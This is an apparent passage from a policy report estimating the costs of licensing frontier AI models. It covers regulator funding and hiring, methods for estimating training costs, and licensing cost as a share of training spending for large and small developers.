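Checking that the reports are accurate could take much longer than reading them. California's SB 53 relies on companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and lets the government verify what they disclose (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment). Ziosi and colleagues expect California to need a stronger system of outside evaluation. An office that verified the reports thoroughly would therefore need some of the same technical experts as a licensing authority, even if it never issued a licence.

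### Taxes, application fees and industry charges

The government could fund a licensing authority from general taxes, from a fee for each application, or from yearly charges on the industry, as New York will. The choice hardly affects what the authority costs, but it affects who pays and how reliable the funding is.

Funding the regulator through taxes keeps it financially independent of the companies it oversees, and the whole public benefits if it prevents a disaster. But taxpayers would be paying to check the products of some of the richest companies in the world, and funding would depend on politics from year to year. For example, the government has given CAISSI a long list of tasks and much less money than outside estimates suggest they require.

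Application fees would make the companies that create the work pay for it. To raise $29.5 million from 20 applications, the regulator would have to charge about $1.5 million each. A large developer could easily pay that, but a small one might not be able to. Fee income would also be unreliable. If only ten applications arrived, it would fall by almost $15 million, while the regulator could save less than $6 million by employing half as many reviewers. The regulator would have to cover the remaining gap of about $9 million by cutting permanent staff or raising the fee. A regulator funded by fees would also have a financial reason to keep requiring licences for models it had come to consider harmless.

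Yearly charges avoid this problem because developers pay whether or not they apply. They are especially suited to funding the core experts and security staff, whose costs are also steady. But few developers would pay them. If five paid equal shares, losing one would remove a fifth of the budget, at least until the regulator raised the other four's charges. A developer threatening to move abroad might use this to demand gentler treatment.

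The law can reduce that danger by fixing the charge in advance and letting the legislature set the budget, so that companies cannot withhold payment or negotiate over it. Voluntary funding is more worrying because a company could stop giving after an unwelcome decision. IFP favours the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for some of the work of CAISSI's parent institute. Such funding might be useful for research or fellowships, but a company should not use it to pay for the review of its own model.

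A regulator can also come to depend on companies for things other than money. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. Khan is more concerned about who designs the tests. OpenAI has proposed that the US centre develop its methods with frontier developers, and Khan warns that a neutral law would then rely on standards shaped by industry, whoever funds the office. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

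Combining a compulsory yearly charge for the permanent staff with a fee for each full review seems best. Smaller developers could pay a reduced fee, with taxes making up the difference.

### Why hiring may be the tighter limit

Khan thinks a US testing centre with $100 million a year would run short of experts and classified computing facilities before it ran short of ordinary computing power. Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, which pay far more than governments do. Apart from its senior leaders, the UK institute pays staff up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the federal salary in IFP's estimate. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there.

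A larger budget would not help much if pay rules kept salaries at that level. If the law let the regulator pay its 15 core experts $500,000 each, they would cost $11 million a year by IFP's method, more than a third of the illustration's budget. Some of them could still earn far more in industry. IFP and the Federation of American Scientists both recommend special hiring rules and higher pay scales. Faster hiring would also help, but Khan notes that it does not narrow the pay gap.

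Public bodies also compete with one another for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two members of the office left for the UK institute in 2025. Others move into industry. One of the Carnegie authors has since joined Anthropic and one of their advisers OpenAI, while another author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread expertise, but a reviewer who hopes for a job at a developer may be reluctant to refuse it a licence. Khan recommends waiting periods between jobs and rules that keep officials away from cases involving a former employer. These rules would make public service even less attractive to the few people qualified for it. Ian Hogarth, a founder of the UK institute, had to sell a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and that stake would now be worth far more.

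Money may still be the main limit for a body as poor as CAISSI. Its teams for frontier assessment and for partnerships with developers were not hiring in late September 2026, according to its parent institute, NIST (2026). Politics has also made recruitment harder. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and the next one resigned within months. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments. Experts who might accept lower pay for useful work are less likely to join if their director can lose the job within a week, or if nobody outside the government can read their findings.

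Turnover among ordinary reviewers reduces the number of applications an office can handle, even if it fills every vacancy. Suppose six of the 25 reviewers leave each year, and the regulator needs nine months to replace each one, counting recruitment, security clearance and training. It loses 4.5 years of work annually and can complete about 16 applications instead of 20. To complete all 20, it would need about 30 posts. An estimate based on the formula should therefore add a margin for vacancies, perhaps 20%.

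### Queues and superficial reviews

If the office in that example stayed at 25 posts and reviewed every application thoroughly, a queue would form. Four applications would be waiting at the end of the first year and about 11 after three years, when a new applicant would wait around eight months for its review to start. The delay would be easy to see, and companies would complain about it.

A regulator that must decide by a fixed date is more likely to cut reviews short. To finish all 20 applications, the reviewers in the example could spend only 1,640 hours on each. They could drop the longest tests, for instance, or accept the developer's results without repeating them, and outsiders might not notice. Under a law without licences, an understaffed office can also ignore most companies. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, predicts that the EU's small team will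 act mainly on complaints instead of checking systematically. It reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030. The German legislator Axel Voss had earlier called for at least 200 in the office's compliance and safety units.

The consequence of a missed deadline therefore matters almost as much as the number of staff. OpenAI's proposal would require the US centre to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the centre had not finished in time. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the evaluators were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. A licensing law could also allow a limited extension, and could require the regulator to publish its average waiting time and the hours it spent on each review. Lawmakers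 could then tell whether a regulator that always met its deadlines had enough staff or was spending less time on each review.

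## Estimating what training costs

Licensing would cost the regulator tens of millions of dollars a year and each developer perhaps a few million in staff time. Whether that is a lot depends on the training cost it is compared with, and people use "training cost" for at least four different amounts. Licensing looks cheaper when compared with a larger amount, so people can choose the one that suits their argument.

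### Four figures for one model

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, shows how far the figures differ. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University, puts the amortised cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. This covers only electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. The chips were worth far more, but they kept most of their value when the run ended, and OpenAI could use them for other work.

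A simpler method uses the price a cloud company would charge to rent the same chips for the same number of hours. Across the models in the study, this price was about twice the amortised cost, because large developers usually own their chips or rent them at a private discount. If GPT-4 was typical, its cloud price was about $80 million.

Buying the hardware outright would have cost $800 million. That figure matters to a company deciding whether it can afford to enter the business, but it overstates the cost of one model.

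The last figure covers the model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used throughout GPT-4's development had an amortised cost of $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total for the four models they studied in this detail, which implies that GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

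| Figure | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $40 million |
| Cloud price of the final run | About $80 million (inferred from the average) |
| Whole development, with experiments and staff | About $140 million to $190 million |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $800 million |

A licence that cost $1 million would come to 2.5% of the first figure and 0.125% of the last.

### Epoch AI's method, step by step

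Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it from the chip-hours used. The calculation below uses BLOOM, an open model from 2022, because its developers published that figure. The two assumptions are marked.

1. **Price the chip and everything around it.** An Nvidia A100 chip sold for $15,000 in 2020. A complete server cost about 1.66 times as much as the chips inside it, and the network between servers multiplies the price by another 1.23. Each chip therefore cost about $30,600 in all.
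2. **Reduce the price for age.** Chips lose value as better ones appear, by about 28% a year. Assuming that training began 1.6 years after the chips became available, each was then worth about $18,300.
3. **Count the chip-hours.** BLOOM took 1,161,261, equal to one chip running for 133 years. If a developer publishes no such figure, one can divide the training compute by the speed that the chips achieved.
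4. **Work out how much value the run used up.** The formula charges 32% of a chip's starting value for each year of use, a slight simplification of the 28%. The result is 133 × 0.32 × $18,300, or about $780,000.
5. **Add electricity.** Servers draw about 75% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and power distribution add up to 25%. Assuming a maximum of 0.8 kilowatts per chip and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for BLOOM cost about $70,000.

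The total is about $850,000, close to the $0.8 million that Cottier and colleagues published. They put the cloud price for the same run at $1.99 million.

BLOOM also allows a check against real spending. The whole project cost about $3 million, and the final run used 37% of its energy. If spending was proportional to energy use, the run cost about $1.2 million, which lies between the two estimates. For OPT-175B, a Meta model, the developers' log implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with a cloud estimate of $1.5 million and an amortised estimate of $0.7 million. The amortised estimate was too low both times, though two small models are weak evidence about frontier runs. Cottier and colleagues expect an estimate for a model trained on ordinary graphics chips to be accurate only to within a factor of three or four. On that basis, the true cost of GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, could have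 been anywhere from $12 million to $160 million.

The study estimated staff costs separately, using weaker inputs. It counted the listed contributors to each model, assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a working year on it, and valued a full year at $330,000, including shares. For GPT-4's 284 contributors, that gives about $19 million for each year of development. Staff made up between 29% and 49% of the total development cost of the four models.

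Pay has risen a great deal since then. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that each employee costs Anthropic over $100,000 a month, or over $1.2 million a year. Higher pay also affects the cost of a licence. At 1,800 working hours a year, an hour of an employee's time costs about $670, more than four times the $150 we have assumed so far for developers' staff.

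The study's best-known result is that the amortised cost of training frontier models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud prices gave almost the same rate. If the growth continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

### The price of reaching a compute threshold

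Legislators need a price per FLOP to convert a compute threshold into money. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They assumed that a developer could rent Nvidia's H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. They counted only the computing for the final large run and left out staff, experiments and everything after pre-training.

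An estimate of $70 million looks low even for the final run alone. At $1.80 an hour, it pays for about 39 million chip-hours. To complete 10^26 FLOP in that time, each chip would have to average 7 × 10^14 operations a second, around 70% of an H100's peak speed in the number format commonly used for training. BLOOM's developers reached 48% of their chips' peak speed. At that efficiency, the run would take 58 million chip-hours and cost about $105 million.

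Heim and Koessler's price also gives a low figure for GPT-4. The model used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $14 million at that price, roughly a third of its estimated amortised cost. Older chips explain some of the gap, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a month before Nvidia released the H100. Salvador's estimate from the same year is higher still, at more than $150 million for a model at the 10^26 FLOP level.

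A low figure for training cost is useful for testing the claim that licensing is cheap, because it makes the licence a larger share of that cost. If the share is small at $70 million, it will be smaller at any of the higher figures.

### What a frontier run costs in 2026

The largest known run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That would cost about $660 million at Heim and Koessler's price, or about $990 million at BLOOM's efficiency. Heim and Koessler also cite research showing that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. If rental prices followed that trend from 2024 to 2026, the run cost about $330 million, but strong demand for chips may well have kept prices higher.

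A range of $330 million to $990 million fits the 2024 forecast of about $1 billion by the start of 2027 fairly well, though it suggests costs have grown somewhat more slowly than the trend. The forecast was for amortised cost, and the cloud price of the same run should be about twice as high.

These cost figures depend on an outside estimate of the compute, which can be badly wrong. According to Kaplan, outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. If an analyst assumed 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a Claude model that used less than 10^26, they would overstate the cost of the run more than fivefold and understate the licence's cost as a share of it by the same factor.

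Kaplan's disclosure is hard to reconcile with some earlier remarks by developers. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected somebody to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. He was speaking about the industry as a whole, and may have been including costs beyond the final run.

### What a company spends in a year

Estimates based on company accounts don't require guesses about chips, but the accounts combine spending on many models and many kinds of work. The best recent source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public in November. It lists compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure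 Expense* (2026).

Two other sources extend the series. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus, leaked in September, gave $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 figure. The table's first and last rows come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You.

| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | Average per month |
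|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $36 million |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $610 million |
| First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | About $3.3 billion |

Estimates of training cost go out of date within months because spending is growing so fast. Anthropic, for example, spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the first half of the year.

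These sums include the cost of running Claude for customers, which is not a training cost. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took an estimated third or less of the compute bill, and most of the rest went to research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). That leaves roughly $6 billion for research computing, before staff costs. If staff costs made up 29% to 49% of the total, as Cottier and colleagues found for single models, Anthropic spent between $8.5 billion and $12 billion on research and development in those six months.

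One final training run now costs far less than a year's research. A run of 10^26 FLOP costing $70 million would have taken about 1% of Anthropic's spending on research computing in those six months, and ten such runs would have taken 12%. Anthropic may also have been training larger models, and some of the money must have gone on models it has yet to release. Even so, most of it probably went on something other than the final runs of released models.

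That is a much larger gap than the 2024 study suggested. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a middle value of 2.2. They had only a few cases to work from. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to the compute of its main run, BLOOM's developers spent about 63% of their compute on smaller models, and the developers of OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the cost of the largest run. The factor of 2.2 may still be right for a company that develops a single model in a straightforward way, but it is far too low for one with a large research programme.

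Before the prospectus, outsiders relied on leaks and investor projections, which for Anthropic's 2025 spending were more accurate on compute than on the total. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* used projections reported by The Information to divide that spending by type. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces the data, gives totals of $9.7 billion overall and $6.8 billion for compute. The compute figure was 7% below the $7.33 billion in the draft prospectus, while the overall figure was about 24% below the $12.7 billion or so implied by the draft's revenue and operating loss. One likely reason for the larger gap is that the projected loss excluded depreciation and similar items.

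Epoch AI's data also cover two much smaller Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai. Compute made up 57% to 70% of spending at all three companies, and research compute alone made up 58% at Z.ai. Compute therefore seems to be the main expense for small developers as well as large ones.

Less information is available for OpenAI. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That includes the cost of running ChatGPT, so it is an upper limit on spending on research compute and probably well above the true figure. Long-term commitments are even less suitable for comparison with the cost of a licence. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $518 billion in future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, but those payments cover years of serving customers as well as training.

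### Which work counts as training

Even a developer with perfect records would have to decide which compute to include in a model's total. That total determines whether the model needs a licence, and most estimates of the model's cost are based on it.

Synthetic data and reinforcement learning cause the most immediate difficulty. Synthetic data is material one model generates to train another. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and adjusts based on its scores. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

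Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little compute (usually about 1%, and 14% in the largest relevant case they knew of), and that developers would have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. They accept that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute, but they prefer to address this by testing the finished model.

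Their second argument is weaker now, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024. The practical objection to repeated measurement still holds. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, the model stays below a threshold of 10^26. Under the EU's approach, it reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and needs a licence. The choice of rule affects the estimated cost much less, raising it from $56 million to $77 million.

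Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can distort cost estimates far more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that V3 learned from. They would count everything a developer spends on a project, including the cost of stronger models used for distillation, data preparation and discarded versions. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets developers omit discarded versions, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole.

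Their rule of counting a teacher model's full computing toward each model distilled from it seems right for setting a threshold, since a developer could otherwise do most of its computing in the teacher and license only a copy that took little computing to train. A cost estimate should instead divide a shared expense among the models that benefit from it. If a company distils ten models from one teacher and counts the teacher's full cost each time, it reports ten times what it spent on the teacher. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are even harder to separate, because the company built R1 on V3's base.

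The same applies to a developer that reuses its own base model. Suppose pre-training costs $70 million and the company releases three versions, each after $10 million of further training. If all three need licences, the average training cost per licensed model is $100 million ÷ 3, or about $33 million. Comparing the cost of the third licence with $80 million, the cost of pre-training plus one version's further training, would understate its relative burden by more than half.

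Casper and colleagues would leave out the cost of a base model that another company released for free, partly because the new developer often can't know it. They suggest counting the cost if the same developer released the model openly within about the previous six months, to stop companies from publishing half-finished models just to avoid counting what they spent on them. Under these rules, a start-up that spent $2 million improving a free Chinese model would have a training cost of $2 million, however capable the result.

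Casper and colleagues also let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for threats to national security, so that a threshold does not discourage that work. Excluding it from an estimate of cost share also helps avoid double counting, because the cost of the licence may already include some of the same tests. Their definition of development leaves out human labour and hardware purchases, so a cost calculated by their rules will be lower than a company's research budget.

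They recommend that developers file an itemised account of all this and justify each estimate and exemption. That would make the figures much easier to compare but add work to each application. They also recommend separate thresholds for money and compute, since a developer can replace expensive human-written data with machine-generated data that is cheap but uses a lot of computing.

### Which figure to compare with a licence

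For a licence that covers one model, the best comparison is the cost of that model's final run. This is the smallest of the usual figures, so it is the strictest test of the claim that licensing is cheap, and it is the easiest for outsiders to estimate. The amortised cost suits a developer that owns its chips, while the rental price suits one that pays a cloud company. When outsiders don't know which applies, Heim and Koessler's price is a reasonable starting point. The purchase price of the hardware is a poor choice, because the chips spend most of their working life on other models.

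If a licence covers a whole company, a year's licensing cost should be compared with a year's spending on research and development, including staff, experiments and failed runs. Counting only one final training run would leave out most of what the licence covers. Both figures also have to cover the same period. A common mistake would be to compare the cost of a single application with a whole year's research budget, which at Anthropic would make the share look hundreds of times smaller than it is for one model.

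The values below can be used to calculate the share. The range for the cost of developing one model is the $70 million training run multiplied by 2.2 to include experiments, plus staff costs, which make up 29% to 49% of the total.

| Cost | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | 2024 price, probably low |
| Final run of 10^26 FLOP | $70 million (about $105 million at BLOOM's efficiency) | 2024 price, probably low |
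| Final run of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | $660 million (range $330 million to $990 million) | Extrapolated from an outside estimate of compute |
| Developing one model of 10^26 FLOP, with experiments and staff | $220 million to $300 million | Ratios come from models released by 2023 |
| One year of research and development at a leading company | About $17 billion to $24 billion | Twice an estimate for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and spending has since risen |

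## Working out licensing cost as a share of training cost

The cost share is the cost of a licence divided by the cost of training. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, made a similar calculation for a European proposal. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the share at 0.07% for the largest models and gives nearly all of the inputs, so anyone can rebuild the estimate and try other assumptions.

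### The Future Society's estimate

The proposal was Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them with outside experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for checking their own work. The Future Society counted only the work the article would add.

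The estimate for internal testing assumes five extra people working full time for three months on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Three are operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest salary found in a job advertisement. Together they cost about €362,500 for the three months. Testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, so at 10^26 FLOP the same team works for 5.3 months and costs €644,000.

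Outside experts charge $3,000 a day, and an evaluation takes ten expert-days a month. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, an evaluation lasts three months and costs about €216,000: about €83,000 for the experts, €103,000 for the company staff who support them, and €30,000 in flat fees. A model that fails needs a second evaluation, and The Future Society assumed that 90% of models this large would fail the first. The expected number of evaluations is therefore 1.9, and the expected cost is about €410,000.

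The documents and the quality management system add €360,000 whatever the model's size, bringing the total to €1.41 million at 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society compared this with an investment of €1.99 billion, nearly all of it for hardware (€1.36 billion for chips and €583 million for other equipment). The rest is €41 million for a year's pay and €9 million for energy.

It concluded that the costs were "negligible" and recommended stricter binding rules than those under negotiation, for models trained with 10^24 FLOP or more. A low share supported that recommendation. However, it assumed high salaries and a pessimistic failure rate, which both raise the share. Its cost estimates therefore don't look slanted, though its investment figure is more doubtful.

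### Dividing by the cost of the run instead

The Future Society used the purchase price of the hardware because it saw capital as the bottleneck. Cloud companies often didn't have enough chips for large training runs, so developers had to buy their own. But the purchase price greatly overstates the cost of training one model, as it did for GPT-4.

The Future Society replies that compliance is also an investment, because it improves a company's reputation, and that it ignored the lasting value of both the chips and the compliance work. These two omissions don't cancel out, because the chips cost almost a thousand times as much as the compliance work.

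Counting only the computing cost of the training run gives a very different share. The price used earlier was $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated $69.4 million from slightly different assumptions, then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gives $104 million. The table uses the $70 million price and The Future Society's exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro.

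| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of The Future Society's investment figure | Computing for the run | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | 1.34% | $0.7 million | 127% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98 million | 0.42% | $7 million | 15% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €1.03 million | 0.22% | $15 million | 7% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | 0.07% | $70 million | 2% |

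At 10^26 FLOP, compliance cost as a share of training cost is about 30 times higher than The Future Society's estimate, but still small. At 10^24 FLOP, where The Future Society wanted stricter rules to begin, compliance would cost more than the computing. Its own figure of 1.34% at that level depends on staff costs, because about two-thirds of the €61 million investment is a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff. A company whose training run costs $700,000 is unlikely to employ that many people.

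The 2% may be too high, because $70 million is a low price for 10^26 FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) price runs by Chinese developers on a slightly restricted chip, assuming that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP would cost $120 million to $560 million, and The Future Society's compliance cost would be 0.3% to 1.3% of that.

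### Checking the compliance costs

The staff time in the estimate looks reasonable. At 10^26 FLOP it comes to about 5,300 hours, within the 1,800 to 11,200 hours estimated earlier for a full safety case. The experts' daily rate may be low. BSI (2025), a British certification body, lists €545 an hour for some of its AI assessment work, or about $4,700 for an eight-hour day. Using that rate would raise the total by only 6%.

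The Future Society took €330,000 of the €360,000 from the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act. That figure goes back to the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The study used an interview with an expert at Philips to estimate what a medical-device company with 100 employees, launching one product, would pay to set up a quality management system and get the product assessed. The estimate was between €193,000 and €330,050.

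The Future Society used the top of that range, €330,050, and added €30,000 for technical documentation. But the €330,050 already includes up to €30,000 for documentation, so The Future Society seems to have counted the same work twice. It also left out €71,400 a year for maintaining the system. The study priced an hour of staff time at €32, which most experts at its workshop considered too low for AI specialists.

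But a company can set up such a system once and use it for every later model, whereas The Future Society counted the full cost for each model. A company that already has a system would pay less. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, made this point after the Center for Data Innovation warned that a small business could face costs of €400,000. CEPS suspected that its critics had reached that figure by simply adding €330,000 and €71,400.

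Commission staff left the quality system out of their own estimate because they thought most AI companies already had one. They said including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* therefore lists only €6,000 to €7,000 per AI application for meeting the main requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. It prices audits of the quality system by the day.

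This dispute matters little for a very large model. Excluding the entire €360,000 lowers the licensing cost from 2.2% to 1.6% of the computing cost at 10^26 FLOP, but from 127% to 72% at 10^24 FLOP.

A more serious gap in the estimate is that Article 28b did not require a licence. Developers would not have had to wait for a decision, and the estimate leaves out the regulator's costs. The earlier estimate of those costs, $30 million to $100 million a year for 20 full reviews, works out at $1.5 million to $5 million per model. If developers also paid the regulator's costs, the total at 10^26 FLOP would rise from about $1.5 million to between $3 million and $6.5 million, or 4% to 9% of a $70 million training run.

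### A formula for the cost share

Some licensing costs are the same for every model, and others grow with the size of the training run. A simple formula separates them:

Share = F/T + v

Licensing cost as a share of training cost is F/T + v, where F is the fixed cost of licensing a model, T is its training cost, and v is the licensing cost that rises in proportion to training cost, as a fraction of T. For example, if F is $2 million, T is $100 million, and the law requires extra tests that cost 0.5% as much as training, the share is 2% + 0.5% = 2.5%. If T were $1 billion, the share would be 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%.

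The cost of writing an application is mostly fixed, because lawyers need about as long to read the law for a $5 million model as for a $500 million one. The Commission's study put the cost of certifying an average AI system at €23,000, or 13.5% of the investment, which implies a system costing about €170,000. The same €23,000 would add 0.03% to the cost of a €70 million project.

Testing and security costs may not shrink in the same way. Larger models usually cost more to run, so each test uses more computing. If the regulator wants tests at regular intervals during training, a longer run needs more of them. A run spread over several data centres needs guards and secure equipment at each one. A yearly charge set as a percentage of training spending counts entirely toward v.

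Other costs rise, but so much more slowly than training costs that they are almost fixed. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs grow by 72% between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, while computing costs grow a hundredfold.

Rearranging the formula gives the training cost at which the share reaches a chosen level:

Break-even training cost = F ÷ (chosen share − v)

With F at $2 million and v at zero, the share is 1% when training costs $200 million.

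| Fixed cost | 1% break-even if v is 0 | If v is 0.5% | If v is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 million | $200 million | Never |
| $2 million | $200 million | $400 million | Never |
| $5 million | $500 million | $1 billion | Never |

If the proportional costs alone come to 1%, the total share stays above 1% however expensive the model is.

The share can also rise because training becomes cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With newer post-training methods, the same $2 million could have achieved similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training. A $2 million licence would equal 1% of the first training cost and 9% of the second, even though the second developer would spend $180 million less. A high share therefore doesn't always mean that a developer is worse off.

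### Estimates for a large and a small developer

The two estimates below use the middle case from the count of applications, in which a developer files seven applications a year for two new models. The work takes 2,600 to 13,700 hours per model and is the same for both developers.

The leading company trains a model about as large as GPT-6 Astra, which costs $330 million to $990 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and also puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions. An hour of staff time costs the company between $150 and $670, and the upper figure is Anthropic's average.

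The small developer spends $5 million on its training run and $150 an hour on staff. At $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer would need a licence only under a low compute threshold or a capability trigger.

Outside fees, test materials and extra computing are assumed to total $0.1 million to $2 million. The regulator's budget is split equally among 20 models, and v is zero.

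| For one model | Leading company: low | Middle | High | Small developer: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 2,600 | 6,000 | 13,700 | 2,600 | 6,000 | 13,700 |
| Cost per hour | $150 | $400 | $670 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Staff cost | $0.4m | $2.4m | $9.2m | $0.4m | $0.9m | $2.1m |
| Fees, materials, computing | $0.1m | $0.6m | $2m | $0.1m | $0.6m | $2m |
| Training cost | $990m | $660m | $330m | $5m | $5m | $5m |
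| **Share without the regulator's budget** | **0.05%** | **0.45%** | **3.4%** | **10%** | **30%** | **80%** |
| Part of the regulator's budget | $1.5m | $2.5m | $5m | $1.5m | $2.5m | $5m |
| **Share with the regulator's budget** | **0.2%** | **0.8%** | **4.9%** | **40%** | **80%** | **180%** |

Belfield's claim that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs holds for the leading company. Even the 4.9% figure applies only if every input is unfavourable at once. In the middle estimate, licensing two models a year would cost the company $11 million, less than 0.1% of the $17 billion to $24 billion a company like Anthropic might spend annually on research and development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $11 million every hour and a half.

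The claim is weaker for a leading company that trains efficiently. A frontier model trained for $70 million would cost the same $5.5 million to license as one trained for $660 million, so licensing would cost about 8% as much as training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so this case is realistic if the threshold is 10^25.

The claim fails for the small developer. Licensing would be a smaller share of the whole cost of development, which might be $15 million to $22 million once experiments and staff are included. The middle estimate of that share is 7% to 10% without the regulator's budget and 19% to 26% with it. Many small developers would still find that hard to afford.

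Two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, are intermediate cases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% of Minimax's spending on research computing over a year, or about $32 million, and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or about $27 million. One licence a year at $4 million, the middle cost for a small developer, would equal 13% of Minimax's spending on final runs and 15% of Z.ai's, but only 2% to 3% of either company's total spending on research computing.

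### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle estimates with the regulator's budget included, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Change | Leading company (0.8%) | Small developer (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final run | $330 million to $990 million | 1.7% to 0.6% | Not varied |
| Training cost used | Whole development instead of the final run | 0.2% to 0.3% | 19% to 26% |
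| Staff hours | 2,600 to 13,700 | 0.6% to 1.3% | 70% to 103% |
| Part of the regulator's budget | $1.5 million to $5 million | 0.7% to 1.2% | 60% to 130% |
| Fees, materials, computing | $0.1 million to $2 million | 0.8% to 1.0% | 70% to 108% |
| Proportional costs (v) | 0 to 1% | 0.8% to 1.8% | 80% to 81% |

The small developer's licensing bill depends most on who pays for the regulator. If taxpayers do, the bill falls from 80% to 30% of training cost.

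Proportional costs matter more to the leading company. One per cent of a $660 million training run is $6.6 million, more than all its other licensing costs in the middle estimate. Security could cost far more. If the law required $100 million of new protection that the company would not otherwise have bought, and that served only this model, licensing's share of training cost would rise by about 15 percentage points. Staff time would then be a minor part of the total, and licensing would not be cheap even for the largest developer.

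### Do fixed costs protect the companies already in the lead?

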